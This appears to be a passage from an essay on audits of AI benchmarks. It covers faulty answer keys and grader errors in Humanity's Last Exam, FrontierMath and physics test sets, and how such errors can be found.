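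In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks on which graders had marked GPT-5.6-Sol's answers wrong. They attributed 143 of these marks to errors in the question or its reference solution, 95 to errors by the grader, and only 12 to mistakes by the model.

One problem is to find how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but it gives no distance or speed. The answer key lists 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered that the time could not be determined, but was marked wrong.

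Another question is whether a mass on a spring with friction can ever return to equilibrium sooner with less friction than the amount that just prevents oscillation. The key's answer is no, but a mass released from rest with exactly that amount of friction approaches equilibrium without ever reaching it, whereas with less friction it passes through equilibrium after a finite time. The author may have meant "without overshooting", but the question doesn't include that condition.

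A third answer key contains an error that a reviewer could have caught in seconds. It gives −√2 for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which can never be negative. The right answer is 2 − √2.

Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose different labels for 56 of them. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, which doesn't affect whether the model was wrong. In 22 cases, or 11% of the 196, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. The reviewers had also seen an AI-written preliminary review, which may have swayed them, much as EngJudge's scores may have swayed the engineering students.

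Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol's score on one of these sets, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, rose from 47% to 79% after the audit. Most of that rise was bound to happen because they dropped 86 of the 202 questions, all of which the model had failed in the audit run. If it had also failed all 86 in the run that gave 47%, dropping them would alone raise the score to 82%. The evidence that the set was flawed is the reviewers' finding that those 86 questions were faulty, not the rise in score.

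### How wrong keys get in, and how auditors find them

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. Under the instructions printed in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reviewers could approve a question without working out the answer if that would take more than five minutes. They also had to discard exact-answer questions that a model had got right.

That filter concentrates errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 60% of the sound questions but never matches a wrong key. Discarding the questions the model got right leaves 380 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 12%. If the model solves 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to 34%. FrontierScience also dropped problems on which models scored highly, so its rubrics could have the same weakness.

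Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Subject experts judged each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times each, and a second group of experts reviewed the results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently proposed repairs for the questions that could be fixed, and 1,143 were corrected, some only in their explanation or formatting. On the items where the question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%.

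The other 689 remain uncertain. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in subjects where they thought experts could settle the correct answer, such as mathematics and physics. They did not include engineering, and most of the engineering questions that failed the first check are still unresolved. This is consistent with the MIT problems, where the right answer can depend on an assumption missing from the question.

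FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days, had a similar audit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

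Checking the answer key takes much less effort for a small exam. In a test of statistical reasoning, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) went back to the exam papers for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that the key was wrong for two questions in a 28-question high-school exam.

### Grading a model that may be better than the author

TheoPhysEval, the physics audit and the check of the statistics exams all relied on disagreement between the models and the key to find wrong keys. This is efficient, but it misses every case in which the model and the key's author made the same mistake. It can also inflate scores, because correcting the key only where a model lost a mark can only help that model. Checking a random sample of the answers marked right would show how large the effect is. Ansari and colleagues did not do this for the 252 questions that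 GPT-5.6-Sol had passed.

When a strong model disagrees with the key, someone should ideally solve the problem again before looking at either answer. Ansari and colleagues did something like this for CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges. Its official solutions are not public, so their experts had to derive their own. This is expensive, and it becomes harder as the problems approach the limit of the experts' ability.

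A model judge can help find rubric errors if its instructions allow it. FrontierScience's judge has to follow the rubric even when the rubric seems wrong. It could still score by the rubric but separately report any items that seem wrong, so an expert would have to check only those items.

Some problems can be graded without anyone knowing the answer beforehand. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, a model has to prove or disprove one of 68 open conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of unsolved problems, for which a program tests each proposed solution and a mathematician then confirms it.

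The nearest equivalent in engineering is to run a design in a simulation or substitute a solution back into its equations. For the beam on the bed, a program can confirm that the forces and moments balance and that the bed never pulls on the beam, but someone has to inspect the beam to find out whether the gauge or the description of the loads is wrong.
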